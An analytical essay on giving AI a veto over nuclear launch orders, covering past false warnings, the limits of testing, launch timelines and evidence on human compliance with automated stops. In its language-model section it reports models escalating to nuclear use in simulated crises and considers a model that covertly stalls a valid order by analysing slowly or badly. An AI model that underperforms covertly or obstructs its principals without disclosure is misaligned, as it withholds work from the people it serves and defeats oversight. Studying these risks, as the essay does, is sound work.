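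Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one accounts for the failures before it. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), the second phase of a National Academies study, recommends using conditional probabilities to capture these dependencies. For an error that occurred once a year, seven safeguards that each miss one error in ten would meet the limit if they failed independently, but a single shared fault could defeat all seven.

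The limit also covers only mistaken launches, not failed valid orders. A machine that vetoed every order would satisfy it but leave the country unable to retaliate. A government that relies on nuclear deterrence would also need a minimum for *g*(1 − *w*), and would be unlikely to accept the limit without one.

A more basic objection is that nobody could show that a country had met the limit. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without a mistaken launch rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly probability above about 0.08. By the same method, it would take about 30 million years without one to show that the risk is no higher than 1 in 10,000,000 a year. The estimate would have to come from a model, and some of the inputs are close to guesses. Barrett and colleagues knew of no case of a leader facing a serious false warning during a US-Russian crisis, so they let the chance of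 a launch in that situation be anything from 0 to 1.

The National Academies' 2023 report expresses doubt that estimates of the overall risk are much use for policy, because there is so little direct evidence. Saltini and Pan accept that confident estimates may be infeasible, but think that trying to make them would still show that promises of human control are inadequate. This does not quite follow, because if nobody can measure the risk, nobody can show either that human control reduces it enough or that a country has met a numerical limit on it.

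A veto alone would be very unlikely to meet the limit. To meet it from the median of 0.009 a year, the system could miss no more than about one mistaken order in 90,000. But if it accepted as real even 1% of the warnings that fooled the commander, it would miss at least one in 100.

The National Academies are more positive about using risk analysis to compare options, and the model is more helpful for that purpose. Barrett and colleagues estimate that the median risk would fall from 0.009 to 0.005 if both countries lowered their alert levels half the time, and to 0.003 if both credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts. The illustrative veto would reduce it to about 0.0009 with no overlap, but only to 0.005 if half the warnings that fooled the commander also fooled the system. The veto would reduce the risk more than moving the submarines only if the overlap were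 below about a quarter, and moving the submarines would create no wrongful vetoes.

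## Could present-day AI tell a false warning from a real attack?

Present-day AI could probably catch many equipment faults, although ordinary software could also have caught the faults in two of the three best-known false warnings. It is much less clear that AI could recognize a real attack reliably enough to justify a strong veto. The past cases help show what affects *v*, the chance of vetoing a launch on a false warning. None of them involved a real attack, so they cannot be used to estimate *w*, the chance of vetoing a valid launch.

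### Exercise data on a live display

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's displays showed a mass Soviet attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that a test scenario had entered the live warning system, according to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House memorandum. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the scenario came from software for testing NORAD's computers and reached the regular display in some unexplained way. Many accounts instead blame a training tape that someone loaded by mistake. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that nobody could reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

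Officers discovered the error by directly checking the satellites and radars, which were working normally and showed no attack. By Brown's account, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed discrepancies within a minute, and the conference judged the warning false in under six minutes. An Air Force history page, *November 9, 1979*, gives eight minutes from the first test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes how, in the meantime, at least ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, the latter without the president.

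Lin's claim that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have accepted this warning therefore depends on where the AI gets its data. NORAD's processed picture would have shown it a realistic attack, while data directly from the satellites and radars would have shown no missiles. To reject the warning, the AI would have needed to know only that the sensors were working and should already have detected something. A short piece of ordinary software could make that check.

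NORAD moved testing to a separate site to keep test data away from the live system, at a cost of $16 million, according to GAO's 1981 audit for Congress, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*. This seems a better protection than relying on a checker to recognize test data.

### A chip that inserted twos

NORAD also constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a faulty circuit began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random.

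On June 3, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and within seconds the number jumped to 200. In less than two minutes, bomber crews received an order to start their engines. Ten minutes later, the Pentagon's display began to show 200 missiles, and then 220 that had supposedly all landed.

In a Senate report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. Yet the threat assessment conference did not end until 32 minutes after the first false display. Checking the data faster might have saved little of that time, because people had recognized the error long before they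 formally closed the alert.

A checker would have needed to compare the messages leaving NORAD with the data coming in to catch the fault at its source. NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other command posts. GAO blamed insufficient software checking of outgoing messages, and NORAD added checks and a display of what it sent. It also changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack warning.

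After June 3, technicians changed the computer program to recognize the error if it recurred. On June 6, while NORAD was running the equipment in the same configuration to find the cause, the error returned and the new check failed to stop it, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The bomber crews started their engines again. The technicians had only three days to build and test the check, so its failure is not a fair measure of what a mature system could do. But they knew exactly which fault to look for, while a veto system would mostly face faults that its designers had not anticipated.

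Even the diagnosis left some details unresolved. An earlier display, on May 28, had briefly shown 9,000 missiles, a number that replacing zeros with twos would not produce, and the suspected circuit did not fail again in tests.

### Sunlight on clouds

On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missile launches. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think high clouds above a missile field in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. The satellite looked at the field from a very low angle, which normally weakens reflected light. Near the equinox, though, the sun, clouds and satellite could line up so that the clouds acted as mirrors.

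Stanislav Petrov judged the alarm false mainly because he thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, adds that Petrov first checked for visual confirmation of the launches. Physics Today reports that he had doubts about the new satellites and that the ground radars showed nothing unusual.

According to Forden and colleagues, Soviet radars provided about 15 minutes' warning of an attack and the satellites about 30, so the radars could not contradict the satellites for roughly the first 15 minutes. Forden estimates that the whole incident probably lasted less than ten minutes. Petrov therefore had to judge a warning from one kind of sensor before anyone could make the comparison that exposed the American errors.

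An automated checker would have needed information that the sun, satellite and missile field were in line, and that this could look like a launch. Engineers could have calculated the alignment years ahead, but they may not have known its effect, since this was possibly the first such alignment after the system entered service. A machine-learning system trained on the satellites' earlier records might therefore have had no similar example. The Soviet Union apparently dealt with the problem the next year by adding a satellite that viewed the missile fields from a different angle.

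Analysts disagree about how close this came to a launch. According to Podvig, Soviet procedure was to wait for confirmation of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before ordering a launch. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake if the satellites had reported hundreds of missiles.

### Five real missiles

A system that applied Petrov's reasoning as a simple rule, objecting to any warning of only a few missiles, would also object when the warning was of a real attack with five missiles. Such an attack might come from a small nuclear power, a rogue commander, or an enemy trying to kill the leadership or blind the radars before a larger strike.

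Russian officers took the last possibility seriously in 1995. A single Norwegian research rocket looked to radar technicians like an American missile that might blind their radars with a high-altitude nuclear explosion, and President Yeltsin activated the briefcase that connected him with military advisers.

The table applies Petrov's rule and two others to the three false warnings and to a real attack with five missiles. "Silent" means the system does not object.

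| The system objects if... | 1979 test data | 1980 faulty chip | 1983 sunlight | Five real missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| working sensors have failed to detect missiles that they should have detected | Objects | Objects | Silent for about 15 minutes | Silent |
| command posts receive different numbers | Silent | Objects | Silent | Silent |
| the attack is too small to make sense | Silent | Objects, until the number jumps | Objects | Objects, wrongly |

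A system that used all three rules would have rejected every false warning, but it would also have wrongly vetoed a response to the small attack.

That wrongful veto might not matter much. Five missiles cannot destroy a large arsenal, so a country with many well-protected weapons can wait for them to land and still retaliate. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated against a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, because they would have assumed it was an accident. Petrov's rule is therefore a reasonable test of whether such a country needs to launch at once, though a poor test of whether an attack is real. If a country has few weapons, or its leaders are the target, the rule could also be a poor test of whether it needs to launch at once.

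### Finding faults and judging intent

Current projects mostly aim to improve detection. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile, and removes false tracks. Other software could look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that suggest a malfunction. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

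Software that removes false tracks might have helped in 1983, if the reflections did not move as missiles do. It would probably have classified the simulated missiles of 1979 as real, because a good simulation gives missiles realistic speeds and altitudes. In 1980 it would have had wrong totals and no tracks to examine. Fault detection looks more promising for a case like 1980, since engineers can record a healthy circuit's normal output and train software to detect departures from it.

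Combining the data could make errors harder to find if the combined picture replaced the separate ones. In 1979 and 1980, officers found the errors because they could compare NORAD's processed picture with data that came straight from the sensors. If the commander and the veto system both relied on one combined picture, an error in combining the data would mislead both. A veto system would be more useful with its own direct connection to the sensors.

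A warning can also be ambiguous when the sensors are working correctly. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training, and one seemed to be heading towards the United States. American officers convened a threat assessment conference because it was unclear where the missile was going and why the Soviet Union had fired it. A fault detector would have found nothing wrong, because the missiles were real and the equipment was working.

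Agahi likewise argues that AI may be good at detecting a launch but may lack the political and military context needed to decide whether the launch is a threat. Designers could supply some of that context, such as notices of planned tests, intelligence reports and analysts' views of an enemy's war plans. AI can now read such material far faster than a duty officer. But nobody can test how well it recognizes a real attack, because no country has ever begun a nuclear missile attack.

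A fault also does not prove that there is no attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of erroneous data. In that situation, a system that rejected the whole warning once it found a fault would produce a wrongful veto. It would do better to disregard the faulty channel and reassess the data from the others.

### Few examples and many trials

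Warning systems produce plenty of data on harmless events. Hart and Goldwater count 3,703 routine conferences from January 1979 to June 1980, and another 147 held to evaluate possible threats to North America. Machine learning systems trained on many examples like these could filter out everyday alerts more accurately.

Serious false warnings are much rarer and more varied. Only four events in those 18 months led to a threat assessment conference: a falling rocket body that a radar misidentified as a missile, the 1979 test data, the Soviet training launch and the faulty chip. Software trained on any three of them would have had no example similar to the fourth.

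Hruby and Miller (2021) also note, in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, that there is very little data on failures of early-warning systems. Recordings of missile launches exist, though designers may have to add simulated data for newer or less tested missiles. They warn that machine-learning systems can fail badly in situations unlike their training data. An adversary could also corrupt the training data or make small, deliberate changes to what the sensors receive, perhaps to trigger a veto. They judged that methods for testing AI against such problems were then at a very early stage.

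Even with perfect methods, testing would need many trials. If a system wrongly vetoes valid launches with probability *w*, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a wrongful veto is (1 − *w*)^*n*. At 95% confidence, the largest *w* consistent with such a record makes this chance 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that *w* is about 3/*n* for large *n*. Barrett and colleagues' upper limit of 0.08 a year, from 37 years without a mistaken launch, is close to 3/37.

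Testers would need about 60 trials with no wrongful veto to show that *w* is below 0.05, the value used in the earlier illustration. They would need about 30,000 such trials to show that it is below 1 in 10,000, which would take 82 years at one realistic exercise a day. A single wrongful veto during testing would raise that requirement to about 47,000 trials.

A simulator could run 30,000 trials quickly, but they would not all be independent. Thirty thousand variations on ten attack plans would mostly test whether the system can handle those ten plans, and the result would hold only for real attacks that resemble them. The thousands of real alerts cannot show how the system would handle an attack either, because none of them was an attack.

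Measuring *v* is just as hard. To show that the system catches at least 90% of false warnings, testers would need to try it on about 30 and see it catch them all. Each would have to be convincing enough for a leader to order a launch, and there has never been such a warning. A system that correctly rejected the 1979, 1980 and 1983 warnings could still miss up to 63% of similar ones, even if its designers had not known in advance that those three were false.

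This arithmetic matters most for systems that make uncertain judgments. If a program only checks whether two messages match, engineers can inspect the code and show that it catches every mismatch, although they still have to test the equipment around it. They can't verify a judgment about intent this way. The evidence that testers could realistically collect might therefore justify letting a system block nuclear use over a few simple faults, but only flag concerns that depend on interpreting an enemy's behavior.

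### Language models in simulated crises

Designers who wanted an AI to interpret an enemy's behavior might use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. In an early study of how these models act in simulated crises, Rivera and colleagues (2024) put several of them in charge of invented countries. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) recounts that most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

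In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident.

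Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full strategic nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when simulated accidents escalated choices that were already extreme. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal, but they were part of particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the other details. The result is still worth following up because a missile warning imposes a very short deadline.

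Jensen and colleagues used single multiple-choice questions instead of long games. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and some of the wording, and gave every version to eight models five times, for about 380,000 responses. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, though the models threatened nuclear use in 8% to 22% of responses. A single answer is not comparable with a long game, but GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies, and the contrast suggests that results depend heavily on the task.

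The models were also inconsistent. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Jensen and colleagues used a setting that lets answers vary and shuffled the options each time, so designers could probably remove some of this variation. Changing the setting would not remove all of it, because small differences in how the data arrived might still change the answer.

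These studies are weak evidence about how well an AI would check warnings. The models played leaders choosing how to prevail over an opponent, whereas a checker would assess whether a warning fits the evidence. Neither study gave the models sensor data or tested whether they could tell if an attack was real. The models are also no longer the newest. Because a veto-only system cannot launch anything, a tendency to escalate would show up as failures to veto launches it should have blocked.

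Inconsistency would be a more direct problem, since officers could not rely on a system that flagged a warning as false on one run but not on the next. A more useful experiment would give a model realistic warning data, some from simulated attacks and some from faults, and count how often it mistook each for the other.

Such an experiment would have to allow for a model that does poor work without disclosing it. Jensen and colleagues found that open refusals and responses with no usable answer were both rare, but their counts would not reveal a model that gave an answer after poor analysis. If a language model responded to the prospect of a nuclear launch by analyzing the evidence slowly or badly, it could hold up a valid order without objecting. This would amount to a veto, but nobody would know to override it because it would not be recorded as one.

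## Does a delay give up the benefits of speed?

A delay matters most when a country is trying to launch its land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them in their silos. This is called launch under attack, and the flight time of the enemy's missiles sets the deadline. Most other nuclear decisions have looser deadlines, so a pause of a few minutes would matter much less.

### Where the thirty minutes go

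A missile from the far side of the world takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast takes about 15. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, spent decades criticizing rapid launch. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018), he wrote that in the most urgent cases, the head of Strategic Command may have 30 seconds to brief the president, who may then have six minutes or less to decide. Sending the order takes a couple of minutes, and the crews need a little over a minute to act on it, so as many as 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the order.

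A missile that has just left its silo may still be close enough for an incoming warhead to destroy it. RAND analysts estimated in 1975 that the missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision, according to declassified documents published by the National Security Archive (2019). By that estimate, the president must decide by minute 23 after the enemy's launch. If the decision takes six minutes, then detection, assessment, the conference call and the briefing must all finish by minute 17.

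Suppose that AI shortens the assessment by two minutes, and that a veto then adds two minutes for the president to reconfirm the order.

| Step | Minute, without AI or veto | Minute, with both |
|---|---|---|
| The briefing ends | 17 | 15 |
| The president gives the order | 23 | 21 |
| The president reconfirms it | No such step | 23 |
| The missiles reach a safe height | 30 | 30 |

The missiles escape just in time in both cases. But without the veto, the president could have spent eight minutes on the original decision instead of six.

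The AI also has to save time reliably. Faster software cannot shorten the ten minutes or so before radar can detect an intercontinental missile. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, concluded that even perfect detection of a large attack would gain only seconds or minutes. The AI might save two minutes when the data were clear but none when they were confusing. Confusing data are also the most likely to trigger an objection, and the confirmed order would then come at minute 25, two minutes too late.

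Designers could avoid part of this problem by having the system check the warning while officers are still assessing it, since it can detect that a radar has reported nothing without waiting for a presidential order. The president would then hear the system's objection in the briefing and know from the start that any order must be confirmed by minute 23.

A submarine-launched missile leaves almost no time for a veto. If the missile's flight lasts 15 minutes, and launching takes seven minutes and deciding takes six, two minutes remain for everything else, and reconfirmation would use both. But prompt launch may not have been possible in this case anyway, and if it wasn't, a veto would not remove that option. In one scenario that the Pentagon studied in 1981, the United States had 3.5 minutes from when the first missile left the water until attacks on the US command system began, and no combination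 of systems and procedures was fast enough to get an order out. The Reagan administration then pushed for improvements.

### When a pause becomes a block

If a warhead is heading for a missile silo, a pause that runs past minute 23 has the same effect on that silo's missile as a block. A submarine at sea could still fire after the pause, and Blair thinks the submarine force could wait months for an order. Chambers and colleagues consider submarines on patrol highly survivable and think bombers could usually move with enough warning. They conclude that, in practice, only the silo missiles are likely to create real pressure to fire before they are lost.

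Some of the silo missiles would probably survive too. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) cites simulations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds survive. A wrongful veto would do far more harm to a country with a few missiles in known places and no submarines at sea.

The president may be easier to kill than the weapons are to destroy. A submarine can retaliate only if someone with authority can still send it an order. James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, warns that if the president died before acting, getting a usable decision from a successor would be very difficult. If the president died while the system was waiting for him or her to reconfirm, the system would block launches from submarines as well as silos.

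### Orders with no missile to beat

The president can also order the first use of nuclear weapons, and the Congressional Research Service notes that such an order need not follow the timetable of an incoming attack. According to Blair, American submarines already have a form of reconfirmation for such orders. If a launch order arrived without an earlier rise in alert, their crews would surface to check that it was valid.

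The silo crews could fire within minutes of a first-use order. Blair thinks a cancellation from the head of Strategic Command would almost certainly arrive too late. A fixed half-hour delay would give senior officers time to question the order, and it would not need AI.

Some orders other than launch under attack do have deadlines, though. The table uses the cases that Chambers and colleagues describe, and its last column gives an estimate of the disadvantage of a ten-minute pause.

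| Purpose of the order | What creates the deadline | Time available | Cost of a ten-minute pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| To answer nuclear use in a regional war | Further enemy strikes, a worsening battle or wavering allies | Hours or days | Small |
| To destroy enemy weapons before their use | Signs that the enemy is about to fire, or is moving its launchers into hiding | Minutes to hours, often unclear | Small to severe |
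| To launch silo missiles before warheads hit them | Incoming warheads | Minutes | Often the same as a block |

A system could therefore impose a long pause when the warning network shows no attack and a short one when it does. This rule has two weaknesses. An order based on a false warning would get the short pause, even though such orders most need checking. And American radars and satellites are poorly placed to detect cruise missiles, so a real attack might produce no warning and get the long pause.

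### Checks that fit the time

An equipment self-test could fit almost any of these deadlines, since checking the sensors exposed the 1979 error within minutes.

An intercontinental missile attack also leaves time to wait for a second sensor, but only if the pause comes early. By minute 21 the radars have had about 11 minutes to detect the attack, so another two minutes are unlikely to add much. But a president who orders a launch at minute five does so before the radars can detect anything. A system with little more than a clock could hold that order until the radars should have reported, and more than ten minutes would still remain before the deadline. This may be the most useful pause available under attack.

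A call to the adversary is harder to fit in. Blair reports that in exercises and real alerts, notification often failed to reach the president's key advisers in time, so quick contact with a foreign leader seems unlikely. The answer might not help either, because a government would deny attacking whether or not it had. A call would be more useful if the missiles were real but the launch was an accident, since the other government might then have a reason to admit it.

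The most convincing way to check a warning of attack is to wait for a nuclear detonation. A Pentagon panel warned in 1970 that without confirmed detonations, perhaps no president could be sure that an attack was under way. But once warheads have exploded on the silos, it is too late to launch under attack.

### The argument over launching on warning

American officials have argued since the late 1950s about whether to give up this check for speed. They often called the policy "launch on warning", a term the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the same way as "launch under attack".

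The strategist Fred Iklé was an early critic of relying on speed. In a 1973 essay, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Can Nuclear Deterrence Last?* (2011), he called time "the best healer of mistakes" and objected that speed leaves too little of it for double-checking and correction. In 1975, as head of the US arms control agency, he told a National Security Council meeting that launch on warning was dangerous and prone to accidents. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, replied that command arrangements could ensure that no missile was launched without presidential authority. That reply addresses unauthorized launches, but a president could still order a launch in response to a false warning.

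Supporters of a launch-under-attack option cared most about how it would look to an attacker. Harold Brown argued in 1970 that a Soviet strike on American silos would seem risky and unattractive if the missiles might already have left. In 1978, when Brown was defense secretary, Pentagon analysts accepted that the option could strengthen deterrence. But they objected that policy should not require a president to decide in a few minutes, even if a president could. The option still entered the American war plan on October 1, 1979, less than six weeks before NORAD's false warning that year. William Odom, then on the White House staff, complained that it was aimed largely at Soviet silos that would already be empty.

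Blair criticizes "jamming", in which procedures in practice press the president to authorize retaliation at once. He quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who recalled that official policy assumed the country could absorb a first wave of attacks, but the military had built a system that pushed the president to launch before the wave arrived. Blair would abolish launch on warning and the silo missiles, and rely on submarines and a command system that can survive an attack.

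Chambers and colleagues, who interviewed 33 specialists, recommend keeping the ability to launch promptly. They point out that the president can always wait, and that officers recognized every past false warning as false before it led to a presidential decision. They think only a massive attack that seemed likely to destroy most of the American force would create strong pressure to launch, and they consider such an attack extremely unlikely. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* reports that the Biden administration took a similar position in 2022. The administration kept the option to launch under attack but said that presidents need not rely on it, because American forces could withstand an initial attack.

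These replies are more convincing about official policy than about practice. The freedom to wait matters less if every exercise has taught the people on the call to expect a launch. The record of caught errors may also be a poor guide. Blair reports that in recent years presidents have several times heard about ambiguous threats while the threats were still unfolding, which did not happen even in the close calls of the Cold War.

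If Chambers and colleagues are right that the United States would hardly ever need a prompt launch, a veto that occasionally prevented one would do little direct harm. They value the option of launching promptly mainly because it may deter an attack, so their best argument against a veto would be about how it affects what an adversary believes.

### Deciding now and launching later

Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, describes "decide under attack", an option between launching at once and waiting with no order in place. After a warning, the president could order retaliation to begin a few hours later. Submarines, bombers already in the air and any surviving silo missiles would carry it out. The president would cancel the order if the warning proved false, but the order would stand if a real attack killed the president.

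Winnefeld wants to avoid both a president who is too unsure to answer a real attack and one who answers a false warning with missiles that nobody can recall. The delay works much like a long pause, but if the president never speaks again, the forces retaliate, whereas under reconfirmation nobody launches.

The delay also provides much better evidence of whether the attack is real. After an hour, the reported warheads have either landed or not, which is a better test than any AI could provide by examining sensor data.

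A president might order a delayed launch more readily than an immediate one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the president ordered a delayed launch after half of all serious false warnings, compared with the 2% assumed earlier for immediate launches. If one cancellation in 1,000 failed, the chance of a mistaken launch would be 0.0005, compared with 0.002 for the illustrative veto. The delay would do worse than the veto only if more than one cancellation in 250 failed.

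Winnefeld accepts that a cancellation could fail, but only if the whole command system collapsed in peacetime or the president became incapacitated with no successor available. He thinks either is extremely unlikely to coincide with a false warning and a launch order. The forces would apparently hold the order during the delay, so a cancellation would have to reach all of them. Keeping the order at a command center would make it easier to cancel, but an attack could destroy the center before it sent the order.

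Falcone and colleagues revived the delay proposal and applied it to warning systems that use machine learning, in which officers may no longer see the raw sensor data. A delay protects against a flawed algorithm, a planted signal and an operator's misplaced trust, even if nobody finds the error in the first few minutes. An AI veto lacks this advantage because it has to detect the mistake before the launch.

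Some critics say bombers already offer a response that the president can recall. Winnefeld answers that bombers are a small part of the force and are rarely on alert. Dumbacher thinks the military is unlikely to adopt the plan because it creates problems for deterrence and reassuring allies.

Winnefeld would keep the option of immediate launch for a president who is certain that the attack is real. But the most dangerous false warning is one that makes the president certain, and a certain president would have no reason to choose the delay.

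If a veto system objected to an immediate launch, it could turn the order into a delayed one that the president could still cancel. The order would still be the president's, so the system would not be starting anything. If the objection were wrong, the country would lose the silo missiles that the attack destroyed, but its submarines would still retaliate even if the president had died. For a country with submarines at sea, this looks better than requiring reconfirmation or blocking the order.

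### The case for an automated response

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, drew the opposite conclusion from the shortage of time. They argued that the United States may need an AI system that detects an attack, selects a response the president has approved in advance, and directs the forces to carry it out. They warned that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president at most six minutes to decide, and that the existing command system might be too slow. If they are right, a system that can only delay or block a launch addresses the wrong danger, because in a real attack there might be no launch order to block.

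They also considered building forces that could better survive a first strike, attacking first if intelligence showed a strike was imminent, and placing American weapons near adversaries to push them into arms control. They admitted that AI has often failed, and that it cannot learn nuclear war through repeated play as it learned the board game Go.

*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019), a reply, disputed the threat. Over long distances, a hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than a ballistic missile, so it allows more time, although its target is harder to predict. For decades, submarines off the coast have been able to threaten Washington with cruise missiles.

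The shortest warning times also apply to only some targets. Lowther and McGiffin quote a RAND engineer who said that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. At five times the speed of sound, it would cover about 550 kilometers in that time. That is far enough to reach Washington from the Atlantic, but not the missile silos, which are much farther inland. Such a strike therefore mainly threatens the president and the command system.

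O'Brien suggests several ways to reduce that threat, including mobile command posts, sealed instructions for submarine commanders, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. Measures that keep someone alive to give the order would also make a pause less dangerous. An automated response would instead remove the human check on a false warning.

*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) quotes the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who argues that a country can absorb changes in missile speed as long as it can always retaliate. Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on retaliation means accepting a first strike, with many American deaths. But a faster launch would not stop missiles already in flight. It could save lives only by destroying weapons the enemy had not yet fired or by deterring the attack.

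### Which benefits survive

A veto on the launch order does not interfere with the other uses of an early warning. Faster assessment can still help officials move the president to safety, bring advisers onto the call and get bombers into the air, all of which they can reverse if the warning is false. A directive from President Reagan similarly required the United States to be ready to launch its recallable bombers on warning, but not to rely on an irrevocable launch on warning.

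The ability to retaliate also survives, as long as submarines are at sea and either a successor can give the order or an earlier order remains in force. A veto that lasts too long means losing the silo missiles that the attack destroys, and sometimes the chance to hit enemy weapons before they are used. A pause that ends by minute 23 avoids both losses, though it may leave the president less time to decide. A country whose whole arsenal is in silos has much more to lose from any delay, so it might reasonably accept only a flag that reaches its leader during the briefing.

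## Would operators obey an automated stop in a crisis?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether nuclear crews would obey an automated stop. The closest evidence comes from hospitals and aircraft, where software regularly warns trained people against what they are doing. Doctors dismiss most mild warnings. Stronger warnings change far more decisions but also delay some correct ones.

Both effects matter for a veto. In the earlier model, a useful veto has a high *a* (the chance that an objection stops a mistaken launch) and a low *b* (the chance that it stops a valid one). Most studies count only how often people give way, without separating these two cases.

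### What makes people comply

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Joachim Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is how people respond when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is how they behave when it stays silent. Whether operators obey a veto is a question about compliance.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that compliance with an alarm should depend on how likely the alarm is to be correct. A veto is correct if the order it blocks rests on a false warning, which is less likely when the chance of a real attack is higher. An officer should therefore take the same veto more seriously in a quiet year than when an attack is likely.

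People do not always follow good advice, even with practice. Wiczorek and colleagues asked 60 students to look for the digit 3 in blurred images. In half of the blocks of trials, a red or green cue first indicated whether the digit was there. Depending on the group, each color was correct 75% to 95% of the time, and the students learned after every image whether they had been right. They would still have done better by ignoring the images and following the cues. The task was unfamiliar and the prizes were small, so the result may not hold for trained officers.

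### Warnings that doctors dismiss

Hospital software warns doctors when they prescribe two drugs that may interact, but doctors usually prescribe them anyway. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and found that doctors overrode 90% of these alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (2025), a larger review by O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, found a rate of about 80%, with individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%.

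Many of these overrides may be correct, because doctors often have information that the software lacks. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues examined, reviewers judged from 3% to over 90% of overrides inappropriate. Because that range is so wide, a high override rate is weak evidence of whether doctors can tell good alerts from bad ones, which determines the value of a flag.

Clinicians seem to accept alerts more often when the alerts are based on the individual patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they process the drugs. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. They overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had used such a drug before, but only 4% when the patient had not. People seem much more willing to override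 an objection when they already have reason to think their decision is sound.

### A block that worked too well

The closest thing to a trial of a veto took place at two teaching hospitals in Philadelphia in 2006 and 2007. Patients who take both warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom and colleagues randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. In one group, ordering both drugs triggered what Penn Medicine calls a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed the combination. The control group had the hospitals' usual safeguard, an intervention by a pharmacist.

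The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Alerts succeeded in 111 of 194 cases (57%) with the block, compared with 20 of 148 (14%) in the control group.

The university's ethics board ended the trial after about six months because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, though none of the patients came to harm. The board had originally rejected the trial because it thought the block was so obviously effective that it would be unethical to give anyone the usual safeguard instead.

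The four delays correspond to wrongful nuclear vetoes that people obeyed. They make up about 4% of the 111 successes, but the trial does not provide an estimate of *b* because nobody reported how many of the 194 blocked orders were medically necessary. The ten-minute measure also fits a nuclear launch badly. A clinician who reordered after nine minutes counted as having defeated the block, but a country under attack could lose its silo missiles if its launch were delayed that long.

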